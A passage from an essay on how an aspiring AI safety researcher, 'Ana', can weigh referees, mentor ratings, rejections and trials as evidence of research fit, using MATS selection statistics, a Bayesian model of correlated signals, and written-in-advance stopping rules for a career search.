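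MATS applicants with a referee inside the field had a clear advantage. Applicants could name up to two referees. According to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. The figure was 11.3% for applicants with an academic referee in AI or machine learning.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no categorised referee, many of whom never finished a full application. Without them, the figure for the rest rises from 7.2% to about 8.9%. Among empirical-track finalists, having a referee at an AI safety organisation predicted who would get a ranking with an AUC of only 0.57. Applicants with such a referee have also usually worked with someone in the field already, and the streams may have valued that experience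 rather than the referee's affiliation.

*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows in the previous cohort by type of referee. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. With so few people and several types of referee to compare, chance could explain both differences.

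Reviewers' scores from the application stage were also available for 59 of these fellows. The scores explained 18.3% of the variance in mentors' ratings, and adding whether the fellow had a referee at an AI safety organisation left the figure at 18.3%. The scores probably already reflected whatever having such a referee indicates, since one of them was for motivation to work on AI safety. However, an analysis of only 59 fellows might not detect a true increase of 5 or 6 percentage points.

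If selectors lower their standards for people with connections, those people should do worse as fellows than the others. In this cohort they did slightly better, which is weak evidence against favouritism. The evidence would be stronger if connections couldn't also influence the mentors' ratings. A mentor who admires Ana's referee may have both chosen her and rated her generously for that reason.

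### What a known referee adds

Employers have a good reason to prefer referees they know. The hiring managers MATS Research interviewed trusted recommendations from colleagues whose standards they understood. If a referee has called only two people excellent in ten years, and both were, it means a lot when they call Ana excellent too. The same praise from a stranger is harder to interpret, because the employer doesn't know how readily the stranger gives it.

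There is good evidence that closeness can bring both knowledge and bias. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants in their own area but were also better at telling which of them were good. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. In a 2013 draft, Li estimated that treating these applicants like strangers would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%.

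Reviewers don't always favour applicants whose expertise is close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites an experiment with anonymous applications in which reviewers gave harsher scores when their expertise was closer to the applicant's. An interpretability researcher may notice a flaw in Ana's experiment that a control researcher would miss.

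Knowledge and favouritism should affect strong and weak applicants differently. A well-informed referee helps the strong ones and exposes the weak ones, while favouritism helps both. In this invented example, half the applicants in each group are strong:

| | Strong applicants ranked | Weak applicants ranked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known referee | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Known referee who adds information | 36% | 2% | 19% |
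| Known referee who brings only favour | 23% | 15% | 19% |

The averages are close to the MATS figures, and they are the same whether the referee is well informed or showing favouritism. To separate the two, MATS would need to know how good all its applicants were, including those it rejected. Li had this information because NIH applicants often publish the work they propose even without the grant, so she could match rejected applications to later papers.

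MATS could follow rejected applicants with and without known referees, and have people who know nothing about their connections judge their later research. It could also give one group of reviewers the full reference and another group a copy without the referee's name and employer, then check whose scores better predicted those judgments. If reviewers who saw the full reference made better predictions, knowing the referee would help them assess applicants. If they only gave higher scores to applicants with connections, MATS should hide the referee's identity.

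### Agreement that looks like fit

Assessors can also prefer applicants who share their opinions. The summer 2026 MATS application asked people to rank risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

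According to the analysis, most of this gap arose before streams made their choices, but its own figures suggest a more even split. At least one stream invited 30.7% of the top fifth to a further assessment, compared with 15.8% of the bottom fifth. Assuming that everyone ranked had first been invited, streams ranked about half of the invited applicants in the top fifth and a quarter of those in the bottom fifth. The top fifth were therefore about twice as likely as the bottom fifth to be invited and, once invited, about twice as likely to be ranked.

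A close match may partly reflect ability. Applicants who have read more about AI safety will know the arguments behind the usual ordering, and careful people may answer the question better. But the score had an AUC of 0.65 for predicting a ranking, while the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed had an AUC of only 0.53. Nobody knows the correct order of the risks, so an excellent researcher could disagree with the reference. A weaker one could also learn which order the programme preferred. Mentors' ratings of this cohort might not show whether a close match reflects ability, because mentors rated applicants on knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it, and so could have rewarded agreement too.

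People can mistake agreement for fit because approval often combines two judgments. A funder who supports Ana's interpretability project thinks that the project matters and that she can do it. If the funder already believed that interpretability was the most important direction, the first judgment has nothing to do with her. If the same funder rejects a colleague working on another topic, Ana might conclude that she is the better researcher, when the funder simply cared less about the colleague's topic.

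Several funders can share such a belief without having reached it independently. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. If the critics are right, three grants for Ana's work might all come from one opinion about what matters, and an expert outside AI safety might find the work less original than her funders do.

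Specialists who want to believe that alignment needs their own skills are especially prone to this mistake. A mathematician who thinks alignment is mainly a mathematical problem will tend to apply to mentors who agree. Their praise then seems to confirm both the mathematician's ability and the view of alignment, although the mentors already held that view. When someone with a different view turns the mathematician down, it is easy to blame the difference of opinion. A mathematician who treats acceptances as support for the belief and explains away rejections could never discover from these decisions that it was wrong.

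To avoid this, Ana should give more weight to praise from people who doubt her direction and to criticism from people who share her enthusiasm for it. Suppose she starts with a 30% chance of being well suited to interpretability and shows a project to two researchers, whose habits are invented here:

| Researcher | Approves if she is well suited | Approves if she is not | Her chance after approval | Her chance after disapproval |
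|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast for interpretability | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Sceptic about interpretability | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

Ana learns little from the enthusiast's praise, because the enthusiast likes most work on the subject. The sceptic's approval is strong evidence that her work is good, since he or she rarely approves of any. Ana could ask both of them, "Leaving aside whether this problem matters, how does my work on it compare with other newcomers' work?" A sceptic who answers "It is very well done, but I wouldn't fund it" supports her claim to be good at interpretability and disputes only whether interpretability deserves another researcher.

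### A test of whether two signals are independent

For Ana's purposes, two signals are independent if, among people who fit the work equally well, those who get the first are no more likely than the others to get the second. She can't observe this directly, but she can check it with two questions.

1. If the first decision had gone the other way by luck, would the second have been less likely?
2. Did both assessors rely on the same thing, such as a university, a referee, an automated score, one piece of work or a shared view of what matters?

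If the answer to either question is yes, the second signal should count for less than it would alone. The first answer is yes for a job offer that depends on her mentor's recommendation, because she wouldn't have had the mentor without the fellowship. If two fellowships reject the same badly written application in the same week, only the second answer is yes. Both answers are no for a good rating from her interpretability mentor and a high score on a different task from a control team that never saw her name or CV.

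Ana often won't know what an assessor relied on, so she should ask, "What did you know about me before you looked at my work?" If the assessor says a friend at her fellowship had recommended her, she has mostly heard the fellowship's opinion again.

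## How to update when the signals disagree

Ana should expect her assessors to disagree. If two of them each have a validity of 0.5 and make unrelated mistakes, their judgments correlate at only 0.25, and they will place her on opposite sides of average 42% of the time. At MATS, where research-plan grades and mentors' ratings correlated at about 0.13, the same calculation gives 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan mentions a Redwood Research paper that got a 3, a 5 and a 9 from its first reviewers. Since ordinary error can explain a conflict between two signals, Ana should work out what they imply together before she looks for a reason to dismiss one.

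### A working model

This method assumes that fit follows a bell curve and measures it on a scale where the average person in the comparison group is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If a signal on the same scale has value z and validity r, the best estimate of fit from that signal alone is r × z. For example, if a mentor's rating has a validity of 0.5 and places Ana at +1, the 84th percentile, she should estimate her fit at +0.50, about the 69th percentile, because on average the other half of the rating is error.

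Now suppose two signals have the same validity and correlate with each other at c. They deserve equal weight, b, so the estimate is b(z₁ + z₂). The best b leaves an error that is unrelated to either signal, since otherwise Ana could improve the estimate by leaning more or less on that signal. Fit correlates with z₁ at r, and the sum z₁ + z₂ has a covariance of 1 + c with z₁. The leftover error is therefore unrelated to z₁ when r = b(1 + c), which gives

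estimate = r(z₁ + z₂) / (1 + c)

Two signals correlate partly because both measure Ana's fit, which contributes r², and partly because they share errors. If their errors correlate at e, then c = r² + e(1 − r²). With a validity of 0.5, c is 0.25 for independent errors and 0.70 for errors that correlate at 0.6. These are the results for endorsements of +1:

| Evidence | Estimate of fit | Chance of being above average |
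|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 0.50 | 72% |
| Two with errors that correlate at 0.6 | 0.59 | 76% |
| Two with independent errors | 0.80 | 85% |

When validities differ, the weights differ too:

estimate = [(r₁ − c·r₂)z₁ + (r₂ − c·r₁)z₂] / (1 − c²)

Suppose one assessor with a validity of 0.5 places Ana at +1, and another with a validity of 0.3 places her at −1. If their errors are independent, c is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. The weights are then 0.47 and 0.23, and the combined estimate is about +0.24. This is still positive, but it is about half the +0.5 Ana would have estimated from the first assessor alone.

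If she has more signals and their errors are independent, she can give each one a weight w = r / (1 − r²), then divide the sum of w × z by 1 plus the sum of w × r.

Acceptances and rejections have to be converted into scores before they can be used in the model. A funder that accepts 7.5% of applicants rejects near misses as well as very weak applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the rejected applicants average only 0.15 standard deviations below the mean, and the accepted ones average 1.9 above it. With a validity of 0.3, a rejection lowers an average applicant's estimate by about 0.05 standard deviations and an acceptance raises it by 0.57.

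Every signal has to use the same comparison group. If a fellowship accepts 9% of its applicants using a selection process with a validity of 0.5, its average fellow is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average applicant. So a mentor who calls Ana an average fellow is rating her well above the people a funder would compare her with.

### Overlapping endorsements

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used a similar model, in which the estimates' errors are jointly normal. They showed that dependent sources carry the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that further sources, however many, can add little. In Ana's case, ten endorsements of +1 whose errors correlate at 0.6 would give an estimate of 0.68. An unlimited number would give 0.71, still less than the 0.80 from two independent endorsements.

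INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that ten similar experts may be only as informative as two or three independent ones. That would be true if the similar experts' errors had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.44. Nobody has measured this correlation among AI safety mentors and funders, so Ana has to guess it from what they knew about her and what they had learned from one another.

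People are bad at making this correction. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people double-count signals that repeat the same information. They scored each participant from 0 (corrects fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping signals. It was still 0.65 with higher stakes, when participants earned nearly twice as much. In a simpler version of the task, reported in the appendix, the median fell to 0. If Ana made the typical error with her two overlapping endorsements, she would arrive at about 0.73 instead of 0.59.

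The result from the simpler task suggests that Ana can address the problem by merging endorsements that drew on the same source before she combines the signals. If an employer and a funder both relied on her mentor, she should count the mentor's opinion only once.

### A warm mentor and repeated grant refusals

Suppose Ana's mentor rates her one standard deviation above the average grant applicant, and three funders then reject her without giving a reason. Suppose also that the mentor's opinion has a validity of 0.5 and each funder's decision 0.3, that their errors are independent, and that each funder accepts 7.5% of applicants. The estimate of Ana's fit then drops from 0.50 to about 0.38 standard deviations above average. Under these assumptions, all three funders would reject an applicant with her rating about 74% of the time, so the rejections don't contradict the mentor's opinion.

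A refusal with a reason can lower the estimate more than all three of these. If one funder's reviewers read her work closely and rated her ability at −1, the estimate would drop to 0.24. If they objected only to her plan or budget, the estimate should hardly change.

The mentor may also be less impressed than Ana thinks. The average rating in MATS's cohort 9.0 was 7.5, so an 8 out of 10 was only about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean and would have moved the estimate of where she stands among the fellows by about 0.2.

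Informal praise deserves even more caution. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former software developer describes taking a master's degree to move into AI policy, then applying to organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report and for every government job that sounded related to technology policy. None of these applications led to an interview, even though PhD students and officials who heard about the developer's background had basically said "wow, you sound super-qualified". The developer still struggles to reconcile the praise with the lack of interviews.

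The compliments and the employers' decisions are easier to reconcile if each group was answering a different question. The people giving compliments were not filling a vacancy or comparing candidates, while employers could choose applicants who had already worked in government. The developer admits having had little hard policy experience and no good answer when one application asked for the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. There were also few such jobs in Canada. The compliments may have been sincere, but they were poor predictors of a job offer.

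To check whether the mentor or the funders judged her more accurately, Ana could give a finished project to a researcher who has never met her and ask how it compares with other newcomers' projects. If that researcher's judgment also has a validity of 0.5, a rating of +1 would raise her estimate from 0.38 to about 0.69, and she should then revise the proposal and keep applying. A rating of −1 would lower the estimate to just below zero and suggest that the mentor had been generous.

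### A rejected application and a strong trial

A trial usually deserves more weight than an application, because the assessor has seen the applicant's work. Suppose Ana scores +1 in a trial with a validity of 0.6, but a programme that accepts 9% of applicants rejects her using a process with a validity of 0.35. The trial alone gives an estimate of 0.60, and the unexplained rejection lowers it only to about 0.55. If she learns that the programme graded her application at −1, the estimate falls to 0.32. Nanda's trainees faced this conflict when they did well enough in his trial but failed the central MATS screen.

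Often the best explanation is that Ana's application described her badly or that she has improved since writing it. But the trial may have overstated her fit, because she had a strong partner or unusually close supervision, or because she is remembering the best of several trials. Someone of average fit who did four trials like this one would get a best result of about +0.8 on average, so if Ana did four trials, she needs to enter all of them in the model.

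MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures each of 791 finalists for summer 2026 was above the median on: the composite application score, the coding test, the research-taste test, agreement with the programme's ranking of AI risks, and the number of AI safety activities. Streams ranked 16.5% of the 188 people with a high composite and at most one other high measure, and 18.2% of the 170 people with a low composite and at least two other high measures. Both figures are close to the 18.6% average for all finalists, so the conflicting measures roughly cancelled out. The accompanying text nevertheless describes the first group as still likely to be ranked and the second as having a small chance.

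Agreement between measures mattered more. Streams ranked about 9% of the finalists who were above the median on at most one of the five measures, 22% of those above it on three and 67% of those above it on all five, although the last group had only 24 people. Part of this pattern comes from how MATS counted, because only the 393 finalists who took the research-taste test could earn a point for it. Streams ranked about 26% of the people who took the test and 11% of those who did not, so a high count partly reflects that someone was already interested enough in the applicant to have them tested.

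A second trial would resolve Ana's conflicting signals better than another application would. She should work alone on a new problem, with a different assessor. If she does well again, she can put the results of both trials at the top of her next application, which would also address the most likely reason for the rejection.

### Praise inside a specialty and indifference outside it

Two interpretability researchers rate Ana at +1, while researchers in other fields show no interest in her work. Both supporters trained in the same group and share many opinions, so their errors correlate at 0.6 and the estimate for Ana is 0.59. How much the other researchers' lack of interest should change that estimate depends on whether they read her work.

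If an academic did not read the work, the researcher's estimate of their own fit should stay where it is. The academic may be busy, or may distrust the whole field. Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, who compares this distrust to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. An academic with that attitude could ignore work regardless of its quality.

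If an outsider did read the work and thought it exactly average, Ana's estimate should drop from 0.59 to 0.55, assuming the outsider's judgment has a validity of 0.3 and independent errors. A judgment of −1 would lower the estimate to 0.33. One independent critic can therefore lower the estimate by more than the second enthusiast raised it, even with a lower validity, because the second enthusiast mostly repeated the first.

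Ana could ask an outsider with relevant expertise whether anyone has already shown her result, perhaps under another name. The answer doesn't depend on whether the outsider thinks interpretability is important. If the outsider points to an older paper with the same result, Ana's supporters overrated the work's originality, and she should lower her estimate. If the outsider searches and finds nothing, indifference to the topic becomes the better explanation.

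### A high self-rating and mediocre results everywhere

Ana rates herself at +1.5. If her self-rating has a validity of about 0.2, a realistic guess for a newcomer, it supports an estimate of 0.30. She then gets five outside assessments, each with a validity of 0.4 and independent errors, and all five are exactly average. The estimate drops to 0.16, and the chance that she is at least as good as she thinks falls from 11% to 3%.

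The simplest explanation is that she is about average in the group she is comparing herself with. If all five assessors compared her with fellows at a selective programme, she is doing well by the standards of its applicants, and she may only have misjudged how good the other fellows are.

She may have a private explanation worth considering. Scott Emmons, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, told Chan that CHAI had once rejected him for an internship and that the trading firm Jane Street had turned him down in its final round. He thinks he does not do his best when solving problems on the spot in interviews. If that is right, interviews underrate him for the same reason each time, and ten would provide little more evidence of his ability than two.

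Ana can also test an explanation like this. Someone who is weak only in live interviews should do well on a take-home project or in a long trial. She should write down the result she expects if her explanation is right, then take an assessment that avoids the supposed problem. If she scores +1 on it, the explanation has passed a fair test. If she gets another average result and finds a new excuse for it, she should stop explaining away results to keep the +1.5.

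Rejections without feedback can have many explanations. In *Not knowing how this ends*, an applicant steadily rejected by jobs, programmes and incubators lists several possible reasons, including heading in the wrong direction, lacking expertise, networking badly and being hard for organisations to understand. Another unexplained rejection would be equally likely under all of these, so the applicant would learn more by changing one thing at a time. If a better-written application describing the same experience gets interviews, lack of expertise was not the main obstacle.

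### General ability, match and the choice between directions

"Mediocre everywhere" is a different result from "mediocre in interpretability", because fit for a direction combines general ability with match. Suppose general ability accounts for 60% of the variance in fit and match for 40%, roughly the proportions that Jackson estimated for teachers and schools. Match varies independently between directions, each signal has a validity of 0.5 for the direction it comes from, and errors are independent. Ana's estimates then depend on where her results come from:

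| Evidence | General ability | Fit for interpretability | Fit for control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 in interpretability only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| +1 in both | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| +1 in interpretability, −1 in control | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.47 |

In the middle row, the control result raises the estimate of her general ability from 0.30 to 0.52, which gives her more reason than before to become a researcher. It doesn't help her choose between interpretability and control, because the difference between her estimated fit for each has shrunk from 0.20 to zero. It would be a mistake to treat the second success as further proof that interpretability is right for her, since it removed the evidence that she fits interpretability better.

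The 0.20 in the top row also needs care, because nobody has seen Ana do control research. It appears only because the model treats her match with control as average until someone tests it. Even if interpretability mentors measured her fit for their field perfectly, the standard deviation of her possible fit for control would drop only from 1 to 0.8.

Some praise is no evidence that a research direction suits someone. A mentor may admire Ana's clear writing or how quickly she finishes experiments, but both would help in almost any direction. Ana can rarely tell from a high overall mark which part of her performance earned it.

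Finding someone's comparative advantage takes another step, because a standard deviation of fit can be worth more in one direction than another. Suppose it is worth one good paper a year in interpretability and two in control. In the middle row, Ana's expected edge over the average person is then 0.7 papers a year in interpretability and 1.4 in control, so her comparative advantage is in control, although she is equally well suited to both. Ten more judgments of her interpretability work could not have shown this, because they measure only her edge in interpretability, and comparative advantage depends on the difference between the two edges.

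Comparing directions takes time. In *How I made my career choices*, a researcher describes spending about a year and a half testing fit, as a PhD candidate in AI safety, a MATS fellow, the leader of an independent research group and a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, before joining the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. The researcher found the process bumpy but very valuable for learning what they enjoyed most. However, their colleagues, responsibilities and experience changed along with the work, which makes it harder to tell how well the work itself fit. Alternating between small projects in each direction would give Ana a cleaner but less realistic comparison in much less time.

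### Whether to keep trying

If Ana's estimates stay low or uncertain, she has to decide how long to go on. Chan, who thinks newcomers give up too easily, advises them to seek evidence about their specific worry instead of brooding over the little they have. He suggests applying to some programmes that they think will definitely reject them and attempting research they believe they cannot do. He adds that many people need the opposite advice. In his view, someone with an impactful job they enjoy should probably keep it, and someone already pushing themselves too hard should stop.

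*Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* makes a stronger case for persistence. It addresses people seeking work in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and overlaps heavily with AI safety. It argues that 30 rejections are very weak evidence that someone cannot have an impact, and that people typically need 100 to 200 or more applications to get a job.

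In a 2025 discussion, *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, Calum Richards of the charity evaluator GiveWell reports applying for about 80 jobs before finding one. A year after one rejection, Richards learned that the reason was short answers that showed too little commitment to effective altruism. Richards had been involved in the movement for nearly a decade but hadn't known to mention it.

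Whether 30 rejections are weak evidence depends on how much fit affects the odds of getting a job. Suppose a well-suited applicant has a 5% chance at each job and anyone else has 1%. One rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.99, or 0.96, so it is almost no evidence. Thirty independent rejections have a combined ratio of 0.29, which is no longer very weak evidence and would lower Ana's chance of being well suited from 50% to 22%. But if the same unclear CV caused most of the rejections, her chance should fall much less, and she would learn very little by sending that CV to 30 more employers.

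In the same discussion, Dee Kathuria, a recruiting consultant at Open Philanthropy, described a personal rule of changing course or giving up after about 100 hours of searching with no progress or positive signal. The right number varies with a person's finances, motivation and the job market. Kathuria found later-stage rejections the most informative and eventually got a job after five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours, so a fixed limit could easily end a search just before it succeeds. These recruiters were talking about jobs in general, and research posts may be scarcer.

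*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends a third option, which is to work out what needs doing and do it without waiting for approval. Its writer had spent about seven months giving priority to applications for AI safety jobs and fellowships. The advice is for people who expect transformative AI soon, can motivate themselves and have enough savings. Following it would give Ana research to show people, which is better evidence than another application. But she still has to show it to someone, or she will lose even the uninformative judgments she gets from applying.

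The evidence that people should quit more often is hard to apply here. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) had people who were struggling with a decision toss a coin. For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, people whose toss came up for change were more likely to make the change, and were happier six months later, than those whose toss came up for staying as they were. Levitt concluded that someone who cannot decide should choose the change, according to *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020). On that advice, an unemployed applicant would stop searching, while a software engineer wondering whether to try alignment research would start. Another difficulty is that the experiment measured happiness, and Ana may care more about how useful her work is.

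### The costs of stopping and persisting

People who stop too early rarely discover the mistake, because nobody goes on assessing them. If Ana stops when she would have become an excellent researcher, the field loses her work and nobody finds out. People who persist too long get more evidence, so they tend to discover their mistake, but persisting can do them serious harm. The former developer in *An AI safety career switch postmortem* gave up about a year after a government placement ended, having lost the motivation to keep up with new research and reached a personal breaking point. The developer writes that persisting might still have been right, but there was no energy left for it.

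Ana can turn these potential losses into a rough threshold. Suppose another year of trying would leave her 6 units of value better off than her best alternative if she is well suited, and 2 units worse off if she is not. Trying is then worthwhile if her chance of being well suited is above 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. If her savings are nearly gone and a failed year would leave her 4 units worse off, the threshold rises to 40%. Two people with identical results can therefore be right to make different choices. A two-week project has a much lower threshold than a year, so she should usually try a short project before committing to a year.

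The number of failures that should take her below the threshold depends on how informative they are. A failure is informative if a well-suited person would probably have passed, which usually requires an assessor who has looked closely at actual work. Suppose well-suited people pass such an assessment 60% of the time and others 20%, and that Ana starts at 50%. She will stop if she fails a set number in a row at the start:

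| Failures before stopping | Well-suited people who stop | Others who keep going | Ana's chance of being well suited if she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 49% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 59% | 6% |

She should stop after two failures if her threshold is 25%, and after one if it is 40%. Requiring more failures makes well-suited people less likely to quit, but it also keeps more poorly suited people trying. Failures that share a cause are weaker evidence, so the assessments should come from different people and involve different tasks. About 50 of the unexplained job rejections described earlier would provide as much evidence as three informative failures.

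This resolves much of the dispute. Chan is right that one or two unexplained rejections should rarely end a career, and his advice to get evidence about the specific worry is also the best way to make a failure informative. But the search for evidence must be able to end in the conclusion that someone is a poor fit, as people who favour a limit argue.

### Thresholds written in advance

A stopping rule works only if Ana applies it to results she dislikes. Suppose she passes one assessment and fails three. If a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each failure has a ratio of 0.5, her chance of being well suited should fall from 50% to 27%. If she decides afterwards that two of the failures were unfair and leaves them out, her estimate will be 60%. Some assessments are unfair, but she is likely to look for flaws only in the ones she failed.

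Writing the rule down first makes this harder. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation intentions and disengagement from a failing course of action*, studied plans for what to do if things go badly. Some participants planned to change course, and others planned to reconsider whether it was right. In one study, when bad experiences preceded the failure, both kinds of plan made people more likely to disengage. This supports making a plan, but it can't show that the people who disengaged were right to do so, or how well people would keep to such plans during a year-long career decision.

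Ana's rule should name the assessments, the result that counts as a failure, the date and the action she will take. She might write: "By 30 June, three researchers who don't know me will each compare one of my interpretability projects with other newcomers' work. If at least two put me in the bottom half, I will stop applying to interpretability streams and do two control projects." She should also decide what result would be good enough to justify a larger commitment, such as leaving her job for a fellowship, so that she can't easily dismiss good news either.

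The next step depends on what went wrong. If a researcher's interpretability projects are poor, that is a reason to try another research direction before considering other kinds of work. Poor results in several directions are evidence about her general research ability, and a reason to consider engineering, research management or work outside the field. If her projects are good but she can't find a job, that suggests the obstacle is money, vacancies or how she presents herself, and it is useful to limit the time and savings she spends on the search.

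80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* proposes progressively longer tests: 2 to 5 hours of reading, 2 to 20 hours of conversations, a project of one to four weeks, then an internship or graduate study of 2 to 24 months. It advises people to continue until their answers stop changing or they run out of the time they set aside. Ana needs the time limit even if she would prefer to wait for a settled answer, because unexplained rejections barely change her estimate, so it can look settled just because nobody has told her why she was rejected.

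She should also list the exceptions in advance, such as illness, a cancelled post or an assessor who never opened her work. For anything not on the list, she can ask herself before the result arrives whether she would count a pass as evidence that she is well suited. If so, she has to count a failure as evidence against it.
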